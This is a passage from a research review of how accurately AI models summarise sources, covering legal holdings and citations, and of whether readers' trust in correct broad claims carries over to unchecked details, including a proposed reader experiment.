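Part of the cause is that agents seldom read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so both relied mainly on search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% of claims for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had much less effect.

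### Real cases and wrong holdings

A court's holding is the legal rule on which it decides a case. The holding is the gist a lawyer needs, while the case name, court and year are details. These details don't imply the holding, so a model can get them all right and still get the holding wrong.

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models gave false answers to direct questions about federal court cases at least 58% of the time. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that the rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, and notes that models have improved greatly since these first measurements. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial research tools that retrieved real cases, and found that the tools sometimes stated the opposite of a holding or mistook one side's argument for the court's decision.

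Newer evidence covers whether cited cases exist better than it covers what they decided. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The false citation rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. They did not measure how often GPT-5.1 misstated the holdings of real cases. They checked 300 holdings that older models had stated for *Large Legal Fictions*, and only 42 (14%) were correct. That 14% is not a fair estimate of accuracy even for models of that period, because Liu and colleagues were collecting examples of misrepresentation.

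They also planted errors in extracts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It reliably caught cases that did not exist. It caught fewer of the misrepresented holdings (83.2%) and fewer still of the wrong page numbers (52.8%), which were the most exact detail.

Checking a holding is easier with the full decision at hand. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Some false claims altered a condition, for instance by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". The best models classified up to 97% of all claims correctly. Models had more trouble detecting claims that the decision never addressed than claims that it contradicted, and they had the most trouble with invented but plausible precedents.

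A summary of a legal rule can also mislead by leaving out an exception. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal agents, treats this as a separate kind of error. Its example is an analysis of a contract's validity that never mentions unconscionability, a ground on which a party can escape grossly unfair terms. Without the exception, the rule is broader and is false for some contracts.

### What can still be said for the gist

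None of this contradicts the rule that a claim is at least as likely to be true as a more specific version of it. "Dulaglutide did better than a placebo in a trial" is a less detailed version of the trial's result, and every specific finding has a safe general version like this. But models often write a general claim that doesn't follow from the finding.

The comparison also depends on how strictly researchers mark. Many studies accept a summary that is roughly right, which is fair if the reader only wants to know what a paper is about. Peters and Chin-Yee are much stricter, and can count a change from "was" to "is" against a summary. Neither standard is wrong, but researchers can't establish whether gist or detail is more reliable if they mark gist leniently and require dates to match exactly, or if they mark conclusions strictly and test figures with an easy copying task.

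The reasons to distrust the gist are also strongest when a model answers from documents. A model answering from memory has no text to copy a date from, and it may get a famous study's finding right but the number of participants wrong.

### A test for broad claims

A reader can find out which kind of broad claim an answer contains by comparing the claim with the most specific statement in the source and trying to imagine a case where the specific statement is true but the broad claim is false.

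| Statement in the source | Broad claim | Specific true, broad false? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | Born in the 1890s | Impossible | Coarser version |
| Better than a placebo through 26 weeks | An effective treatment | Yes, if the benefit fades after 26 weeks | Generalisation |
| The evidence is admissible if the witness is unavailable | The evidence is admissible | Yes, if the witness is available | Generalisation |
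| Ahab hunts a white whale | The novel is about obsession | Yes, if the hunt serves another theme | Interpretation |

If the broad claim cannot be false while the specific statement is true, confirming the specific statement also confirms the broad claim. A generalisation needs evidence about the people, times or conditions it adds, and an interpretation needs a reading of the whole text. Imagining a situation where the specific statement is true but the broad claim is false also shows what evidence to look for, which in the dulaglutide example is a longer trial.

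The test requires access to the source. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover it. A reader can find the 26 weeks in a minute if the answer links to the trial. If the answer offers only "effective and safe", without a link, the reader cannot tell what was left out and should treat the claim as unchecked, however general it sounds.

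## Designing a test of whether trust carries over

A reader who can't trace a claim to its source may judge an unfamiliar date by the familiar statements around it. To test for this carry-over, an experimenter would change the broad claims, keep the details the same, and record how much readers believe the details. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run similar experiments since the 1990s on people who supervise several automatic aids, one of them faulty.

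### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Too much trust and too little both do harm. In one of their cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators lost much of the benefit of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

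Calibration and resolution are two of three properties that describe how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a model gets 90% of decades and 50% of full dates right, and a reader believes both at 70%. The reader's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but its resolution is zero because it is the same for decades and full dates.

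Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to one part of a system rather than the whole. It is functional when someone trusts an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land, and temporal when trust follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes the same three properties in a review of trust in coding assistants. Functional specificity matters most for prose answers. A reader whose trust is highly specific in this sense would trust a model's dates according to its record on dates, even if it described the plot well.

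### One faulty aid among several

Component-specific trust means judging each aid on its own record, while system-wide trust means one aid's record affects trust in the others. Early results pointed to component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes a study by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in the faulty subsystem changed independently of trust in the other two.

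Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automatic aid, and the aids differed in reliability. People seemed to form one overall impression of reliability and apply it to both. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the aids in this line of work were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time.

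With two gauges, one bad aid is half of the system, so other researchers added more:

- Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but the rates at which they agreed with each aid were still largely system-wide.
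- Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, with one aid at 70% and seven that never failed. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids, and it spread further when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real problems.
- Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, gave people four drones that identified targets. When one was inaccurate, people checked the drones' identifications more often, took longer over it, and rated the three perfect drones as less trustworthy.

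Making the aids look different doesn't seem to limit the spread of distrust among them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which distrust spread among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape just as it did among four similar ones.

Surveys about imagined events support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. Those whose version included oxygen masks dropping by mistake gave lower trust ratings to the aircraft's devices, including the autopilot and landing gear. Rice and colleagues report the same effect for 94 people in the United States, and for another 120 who imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. However, their main test averages trust over five devices, including the one that failed, so a loss of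 trust in that device alone would also lower the average. This objection applies less to the European result, because the drop in trust didn't clearly differ between devices.

### Trust that spreads upwards

Nearly all of this work measures how a bad part lowers trust in good ones, whereas the worry about AI answers is that good parts raise trust in a bad one. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) comes closest to testing this. Ross had 329 people search video clips of a building for terrorists, bombs and unconscious civilians. Everyone outside a control group had advice from two aids, each right either 75% or 95% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated their trust in a 75% aid at 6.03 when it was paired with a 95% aid and 5.59 when it was paired with another 75% aid.

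That is upward carry-over of 0.44 points, but the evidence for it is weak. Ross got p = 0.04 with a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction; a two-tailed test would give about 0.09. The effect was largest when people believed the aids were two human students (6.30 against 5.40). It was almost zero with two robots of the same type (5.67 against 5.63), where Ross had expected it to be strongest. Two claims by one chatbot are probably more like the two identical robots than like the students.

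Lopez and colleagues found a different kind of spread. In their experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through a voice assistant. For 12 rounds every assistant worked perfectly. For the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time. Half of the students had one voice for the whole house and half had a different voice in each room. These are their average trust ratings, out of 100:

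| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, only trust in the faulty living room changed significantly. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose by 17 to 23 points, as if the faulty room had made them look good. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because ratings changed for rooms that worked as before. They also acknowledge that these students may just have been learning how reliable the other rooms were. Either way, a test on readers has to allow for a contrast effect, where an obvious error makes the remaining claims more believable.

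### How far a gauge resembles a sentence

Like the one-voice house, a chatbot's answer delivers every part from a single source, with nothing to mark the boundaries between them. This should make system-wide trust more likely. But a reader's situation differs from an operator's in at least two large ways. Operators see dozens of trials and often learn at once whether the aid was right, so they can build up a record for each gauge. A reader usually sees a claim once and may never find out whether it was right, so they have to judge a detail such as a date from whatever else is on the page.

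Errors in an answer also tend to occur together, as they do in references, so a reader who sees that the themes are wrong is right to doubt the date. In the gauge experiments, faults in the aids were unrelated, so it was a mistake to distrust one aid because another was faulty.

Right themes justify much less than that, because they are so common. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(date right | themes right) ≤ P(date right) ÷ P(themes right)

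Suppose a reader would give a date a 60% chance of being right if it appeared alone, and knows that the model gets the themes right in 95% of its answers. After seeing correct themes, the reader should raise that chance to at most 0.60 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 63%. The increase is small because nearly every answer has correct themes, including most of those with a wrong date. The limit is looser for a reader new to the model, who learns from the themes how good the model is in general. Before calling carry-over a mistake, a researcher has to show that it exceeds what correct themes justify. That requires counting how often the dates in real answers are right when the themes are right.

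### The experiment

The core of the design is a detail that never changes. Take *Moby-Dick*, which came out in New York on November 14, 1851, and give every reader the same false date:

| Version | Broad claim | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The novel is about whaling and obsession. | It came out in New York on November 4, 1851. |
| Wrong | The novel is about courtship in a country village. | It came out in New York on November 4, 1851. |
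| Absent | None | It came out in New York on November 4, 1851. |

Most readers will recognise the broad claim as right or wrong, and almost nobody will know the day. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose about 30 subjects with a familiar gist and an unfamiliar detail, including people, places and laws as well as books.
2. Write one sentence with the detail for each subject, true for half of the subjects and false for the other half.
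3. Add the broad claims to make the three versions, keeping the detail in the same position where possible.
4. Show each reader every subject once, ten in each version, and rotate the versions so that every detail appears equally often in all three.
5. Give the readers something to do with the answers, such as filling in a library catalogue, and let them look things up.
6. Record whether they checked each claim and whether they used it, and then ask how likely they think it is to be true.
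7. At the end, ask which answers had got the gist wrong, since an error that a reader missed can't have affected trust.

If the average belief in the same false date is 78% after correct themes and 60% with no themes, carry-over is 78 − 60 = 18 points. The version without themes is essential. Comparing only the right and wrong versions would add together the trust that correct themes lend and the trust that wrong ones destroy, and most of the work on gauges concerns the latter. With all three versions, a researcher can tell several outcomes apart:

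| Right | Absent | Wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 60% | 45% | Right themes added 18 points and wrong ones removed 15 |
| 60% | 60% | 45% | Wrong themes did damage, but right ones added nothing |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Readers judged the date on its own |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | Contrast, as in the house with one voice |

The version without themes is also shorter, and readers may find a longer answer more convincing. Half of the readers should therefore see it with filler as long as the themes that is unrelated to the subject, such as a remark on how libraries record publication dates. If the filler raises belief as much as the themes do, the cause is length or fluency rather than the content of the themes.

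Readers' belief in the true details matters too. If correct themes raise belief in true and false dates by the same 18 points, readers have become more confident but no better at telling them apart. If the themes raise belief only in the true dates, there is little to worry about.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each reader rates one date, the usual formula gives only about 31 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect, and about 393 for a 5-point effect. Having each reader rate several dates reduces these numbers, but the test still needs a good range of subjects, because even thousands of ratings of one date in one novel would show only how people react to that date.

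### The trust gap at each level

Carry-over shows what the broad claims do to belief. How far belief in ordinary answers departs from accuracy is a separate measurement, the trust gap:

trust gap = average belief − accuracy

A positive gap means too much trust. Here is an invented trust profile for claims about when people were born:

| Level of detail | Accuracy | Belief | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
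| Century | 95% | 90% | −5 |
| Decade | 85% | 88% | +3 |
| Year | 70% | 86% | +16 |
| Full date | 50% | 84% | +34 |

Accuracy falls by 45 points from top to bottom, while belief falls by 6. These readers have some resolution, since they trust full dates least, but their trust falls only about an eighth as much as accuracy does.

An average over all the claims can hide this almost completely. Suppose that, of 20 claims, ten give only a century, six a decade, three a year and one a full date. Average belief is 88.5% and average accuracy is 86%, so the overall gap is 2.5 points, which most researchers would call good calibration. Readers trust the ten centuries slightly too little, which offsets most of their excess trust in the years and the full date. With five claims at each level, the same readers would have an overall gap of 12 points. Asking people only how much they trust the answer as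 a whole is even less informative, because nobody knows how they weigh its parts.

The experiment can show how much of the gap in the profile comes from carry-over. Suppose that readers' belief in full dates falls from 84% to 66% when the researcher removes the broad claims. Carry-over then accounts for 18 of the 34 points. The other 16 remain even when the date stands alone, perhaps because an exact date looks as if somebody has checked it. Separating gist from detail more clearly would not reduce those 16 points.

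### Belief, checking and use

Lee and See argue that trust alone doesn't determine reliance, because intentions and practical matters, such as whether there is time to act, come between the two. The experiments support this. In Ross's, a strong partner raised trust in the weak aid, but people agreed with the weak aid about 77% of the time either way. A weak partner didn't significantly lower trust in the strong aid, but it did lower agreement with that aid from 85% to 83%. Lopez and colleagues found that the number of voices changed trust in the working rooms but had no detectable effect on how often people used the assistants.

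Agreement with an aid is a poor measure of reliance on it. In an earlier test with a single video, people working without an aid were right about 82% of the time. At that rate, someone who completely ignored a 75% reliable aid would still agree with it on more than 60% of the clips because both were right. An obscure date avoids this problem, since hardly anyone would write "November 4, 1851" in a catalogue without having copied it.

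A shift in belief changes checking only under certain conditions. Suppose that using a wrong date costs a reader 50 cents and that looking it up always gives the right answer. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − belief) × 50 cents > cost of checking

At 60% belief, the left side is 20 cents, and at 78% it is 11 cents. If avoiding the effort of checking is worth 15 cents to the reader, they check at 60% but not at 78%, so carry-over stops the check. At 5 cents they check in both cases, and at 30 cents in neither. An experiment with a very easy or very tedious look-up could therefore find a large effect on belief and none on behaviour. Varying the effort is better, for instance by making the source open at once for some readers and after 20 seconds for others.

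### Prior knowledge

Prior knowledge affects the test, because a reader who already knows the date doesn't need to trust the answer for it, and one who has never heard of *Moby-Dick* can't tell that the themes are right. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) accounts for prior knowledge by recording people's own judgement before they see the aid's recommendation. Correct recommendations raised trust by different amounts depending on whether that first judgement had been right.

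The same step would be risky here, because readers who are asked for the date in advance would learn that the study is about dates. A separate group from the same population can answer the questions instead, and the researcher can drop any detail that more than a few of them know. For the themes, the simplest approach is to have everyone first read a short plot summary that gives no dates.

If the books are invented, readers have no prior knowledge of them. But the researcher then has to supply a catalogue for readers to look things up in, and readers may be more suspicious of an unknown novel than a famous one. Including both real and invented books would show whether the choice affects the results.

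### Asking about a claim

Asking readers to rate the date draws their attention to it. Many would otherwise have read past it, and some will begin to doubt it. To limit this effect, the researcher can first record, without comment, whether readers check the date and use it, and ask about belief only after the task. By then readers may have forgotten the wording, so the question has to repeat the claim. Readers who checked the claim will base their ratings on the source. The researcher should analyze those ratings separately rather than discard them, because the decision to check is itself a result.

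To test whether rating claims changes how people read, researchers can have a random half of the readers rate each claim as they read and the other half only at the end. If the first half check dates far more often, the questions are changing the behaviour the study is meant to record. The order of the questions could also distort the ratings, because someone who has just rated three themes as certainly true may give the date the same rating out of habit.

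Feedback should also come only at the end. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a study of trust in machine translation, describes an experiment in which people's trust fell much further after they accepted a wrong suggestion than after they rejected one. If readers got feedback during the task, those who believed the first false date would have a different level of trust for the rest of the study from those who did not.

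### Incentives

Readers with nothing at stake have little reason to check anything. The students in the simulated house faced no time pressure and no penalty for errors, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would have behaved with something to lose. *Fluency Over Adequacy* also describes a route-planning study by de Vries and colleagues that measured trust in three ways: a five-point rating, how often people chose the automatic planner over planning by hand, and how much they wagered on each trial. All three fell when the planner made more errors.

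Payment can also make the stated beliefs more honest. Under a rule called the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the distance between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If readers start with a dollar for each claim and lose the penalty from it, someone who thinks a date is 60% likely to be right can expect to keep 76 cents by saying 60%, but only 67 cents by saying 90%. Readers can expect to earn the most by stating their real beliefs. Some won't see this from the formula, so it helps to tell them in plain words and give them a few practice rounds.

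If the stakes are high for every claim, participants will check everything and carry-over will disappear from the results. Few readers of a chatbot's answer face such stakes. Using two levels of payment would cover more of real use than using either alone. One would make participants about as indifferent as everyday readers, and the other about as careful as someone preparing text for print.

### Experts and lay readers

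Lee and See report that pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, adds that pilots and students reacted in much the same way when an aid's reliability changed. So experience may raise general trust without changing how trust responds to errors. Carry-over is the difference in trust between two versions, so higher trust in both would leave it unchanged but increase the trust gap.

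A reader of AI answers can be an expert on the subject or on chatbots. A literary scholar will notice a subtly wrong theme that other people miss, so the wrong version is a stronger treatment for the scholar. A librarian who uses chatbots every day may know little about the novel but a good deal about how often such dates are false. Rice and colleagues asked participants how often they used automated devices and how much they knew about them, and neither answer predicted how far distrust spread. The only reliable predictor was how negatively people felt when devices fail. But only about 50 to 60 people in each survey had read about a failure, so the surveys could easily have missed a moderate effect of expertise.

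Practice with one system may matter more. Lopez and colleagues point out that most experiments last about an hour, and that the only three to run over several days were all among the few that found component-specific trust. A single session with people new to a chatbot could therefore find more carry-over than exists among its regular users. Bringing the same readers back for a week and telling them after each session which details were false would show whether they learn to distrust the dates while still believing the themes.

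## What experiments on readers have found

No published experiment seems to have changed the broad claims in an AI answer, kept the details the same and measured how strongly readers believe those details. Researchers have varied other things, such as whether an answer comes with supporting details, citations or passages from its source. Their results are indirect evidence on whether trust in the broad claims carries over to the details, because they show how often readers accept wrong answers but seldom which part of an answer persuaded them. Records of real conversations don't settle the question either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they contain what users say next and very little about what users privately believe.

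### Ten scientists and their own papers

One small study comes close to testing this, because it recorded which errors readers noticed in answers that mixed gist and detail. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to judge answers about papers they had written. Each chose three papers and wrote twelve questions. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model, retrieved sentences from the papers and wrote the answers.

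Each session lasted two hours and had two parts. The scientists first read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then went through a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors, which the researchers had drawn up after an earlier round with other scientists. These are the numbers of scientists, out of ten, who reported each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Without the checklist | Further reports with it |
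|---|---|---|
| Misread the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right concepts, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented measurements or statistics | 1 | 0 |
| False citation information | 1 | 8 |

Eight of the ten noticed wrong details beside correct concepts without any help, so a correct gist did not stop them from checking further. That counts against a strong form of carry-over in trust from gist to details, but only for readers like these. They had written the papers and knew the right values, whereas most people ask a chatbot about things they don't already know.

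The citations are more revealing because few people know the details of a reference by heart, even in their own field. The scientists were exacting about numbers, tables and equations, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another noticed an error by chance, because it was in the scientist's own name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that most of the scientists didn't know that models invent references, and that checking bibliographic details is tedious when time is short.

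Everyone used the checklist on a second reading, which can turn up errors even without a checklist. The other rows give some reason to doubt that rereading explains the whole increase, because reports of invented page numbers and measurements barely grew, though they had as much room to grow as reports of false citations. But the answers may have contained fewer faults of those kinds. Giving half of the scientists the checklist from the start would have separated its effect from that of rereading.

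The sample of ten people is also very small. Even if it were random, which it was not, one in ten would be compatible with a true share of up to about 45%, and eight in ten with a share from about 44% to 97%. The count of eight is a little uncertain because the text of the paper names only five scientists who found false citations with the checklist. The table also counts people rather than errors, so a scientist who caught one of six wrong values in twelve answers counts the same as one who caught all six.

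### Supporting details raise agreement

Ordinary readers without such knowledge took part in a larger experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 adults in the United States difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional model called Theta supplied an answer to each. The answer was right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of supporting details, and came with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations. The table shows how often they submitted Theta's answer as their own:

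| Theta's answer | Alone | With details | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with bare wrong answers is high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers simply looked more plausible.)

When answers had no links, adding details raised readers' agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by nearly 5. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.6 to 5.5 when the answer was right and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from at least about two thirds to 28% in both cases.

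In this experiment, trust spread from the details to the gist, whereas carry-over runs from the gist to the details. The two could easily work together. A reader who accepts the gist because of the details may then believe the details because the gist seems right.

Three of the twelve wrong answers with details contradicted themselves. One answer from Theta was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its details gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Agreement with these three answers was 69.7%, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent details and about 73% for wrong answers without details. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the details' persuasive effect, but most readers still accepted an answer that the next few lines disproved. This comparison is weaker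 than the main one because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which readers may have found easier.

Length can have a similar effect. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when the answers came with the models' usual explanations. They used the term "calibration gap" for the difference between readers' confidence and the models' confidence, which they computed from the models' internal probabilities. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Longer explanations usually contain more details too, so this result can't show whether length or detail raised readers' confidence. The filler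 version in the *Moby-Dick* experiment is meant to separate the two.

### Why an exact claim sounds known

People have good reason to treat detail as a sign of knowledge when they listen to one another. In the 1990s, the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described how speakers have to balance accuracy against usefulness, since a wide estimate is more likely to be right but a narrow one is more useful. They also found that listeners often prefer a narrow range that just misses the true figure to a very wide one that contains it. Morris Goldsmith and Asher Koriat found that when people answering from memory could choose how precise to be, they tended to give the finer answer if they were confident enough in it and otherwise gave a coarser one.

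Someone who says "the fourteenth of November" therefore probably knows the date. Suppose a friend knows the full date of half the events you ask about. She gives a full date 90% of the time when she knows it and 10% of the time when she doesn't; otherwise she says something like "in the 1850s". By Bayes' rule,

P(she knows | she gives a full date) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose a language model also knows half of the dates but gives a full date every time. There is a 50% chance that it knows any date it gives. A reader who trusts the model's dates as much as the friend's will be 40 percentage points too confident, regardless of the surrounding text.

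Some models almost never decline to answer. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered nearly every question and got most of them wrong. An exact answer is better evidence of knowledge when the model often declines, but a reader can't tell from one answer how often it does.

Irrelevant details can also persuade. In a 1989 study by Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus, people acted as jurors in a written case about a robbery and murder. They were more inclined to find the defendant guilty when a prosecution witness gave more detailed testimony, even if the details were trivial and unrelated to the culprit. The jurors apparently took the details as a sign that the witness had paid attention and had a good memory. That inference is reasonable for a witness, who has to remember what a customer bought in order to mention it, but a language model can produce a shopping list whether or not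 any source contains one.

These older studies concern people, and nobody has repeated the courtroom experiment with a chatbot's answers in place of testimony. A test would be fairly easy to run. Two groups would read the same correct summary of a novel's plot, but one would read that the novel came out in 1851 and the other that it came out on November 14, 1851. Both would then rate how much they believed the summary. Higher ratings from the second group would show that the exact date had made the gist more credible.

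### Citations as a reason not to check

A citation is a detail that is meant to help readers check the others. To test how citations affect trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got random links that the system had found for other people's questions.

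Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. The increases were statistically significant but small, under a fifth of a standard deviation.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that citations raised trust even when random, but the evidence is thin. In their statistical model, citations add 0.39 points and random ones take away 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 on a ten-point scale. They report no test of whether that gain differs from zero across all the answers. The analysis also treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, and this makes small differences look more certain than they are. Read cautiously, the results suggest that relevant citations raise trust a little and that random ones may raise it very slightly.

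People checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address. The answers people checked had lower trust ratings, but the data can't show whether doubt led people to check or seeing the address lowered their trust. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, but they may not have been able to tell from the address alone that the source was irrelevant.

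Links helped more in the experiment with Theta. When answers had no supporting details, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and the questions had definite answers, so anyone who opened a link had a fair chance of finding out whether Theta was right. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave links, people who opened at least one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links rather than to opening them.

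Links also raised readers' confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The two experiments therefore agree more than they seem to. Visible sources make people more confident whether or not they open them, but improve their judgement only if the sources are good and people read them.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened. 82 people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were not detectably more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong, but those who trusted chatbots more in general looked elsewhere less. People whose trust was one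 standard deviation higher also had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

All six questions asked for one specific fact, such as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic right, so the experiment can't show whether people check details more often than gist. But people who check every claim, or none, aren't choosing what to check by how specific it is. Many people seem to check none. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on output from language models without verifying its accuracy.

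Tone also mattered. Half of the participants used a chatbot with emojis and friendly phrases, and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used the neutral version. The gist and details were the same in both versions, so an experiment on carry-over also has to keep the tone constant.

In *Who says that's true?*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari followed 30 people as they looked into everyday questions about science, health and food. When people searched with a chatbot, many checked only whether it had represented its chosen sources accurately, instead of comparing several sources themselves. This check could catch a wrong dose or date, but it would not reveal that a better study had reached the opposite conclusion.

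### Passages, full texts and one-sided explanations

Another way to help readers is to put the evidence next to the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this with 162 people, 54 in each group. The participants judged 15 answers about three articles on the conservation of threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third had an explanation by a language model.

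The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but this hides large differences in the kinds of mistakes they made. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages:

| Evidence shown | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
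| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

Readers given an explanation accepted most of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among readers of the full article. But they trusted the explanations no more than other readers trusted the article or the paragraphs. So a confident text from one source raised belief in what another had written, which is a kind of carry-over between sources rather than from gist to detail.

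The study's design favored the explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. For some wrong answers, the model didn't follow the instruction and explained why the answer was wrong. The result shows how persuasive a one-sided explanation can be. One that weighed both sides might do much less harm.

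After the experiment, they also split the answers into simple ones, which gave a location or a technology, and synthesised ones, which listed threats, summarised the main finding or recommended actions. On simple answers, people were about equally accurate whatever evidence they had. On synthesised answers, people with an explanation were less accurate than people with the full article, by 0.57 standard deviations, but their acceptance rate was 1.46 standard deviations higher.

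This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing broad claims with specific ones, but it doesn't show that readers are more gullible about gist, because the synthesised answers also contained plenty of detail. One correct answer said that feeding predators had cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. Its wrong counterpart said that the feeding had led to a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in sightings of predators. Both answers are right that the feeding helped the birds, and they differ only in the measures and figures. The wrong answer about location, by contrast, gave Alberta instead of Scotland, so even the continent was wrong.

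People may have accepted more wrong synthesised answers because the gist was right (carry-over), or because the answers were longer and harder to check. Writing the wrong answers in two versions, one with a false gist and one with only a false figure, would have separated these explanations without more participants.

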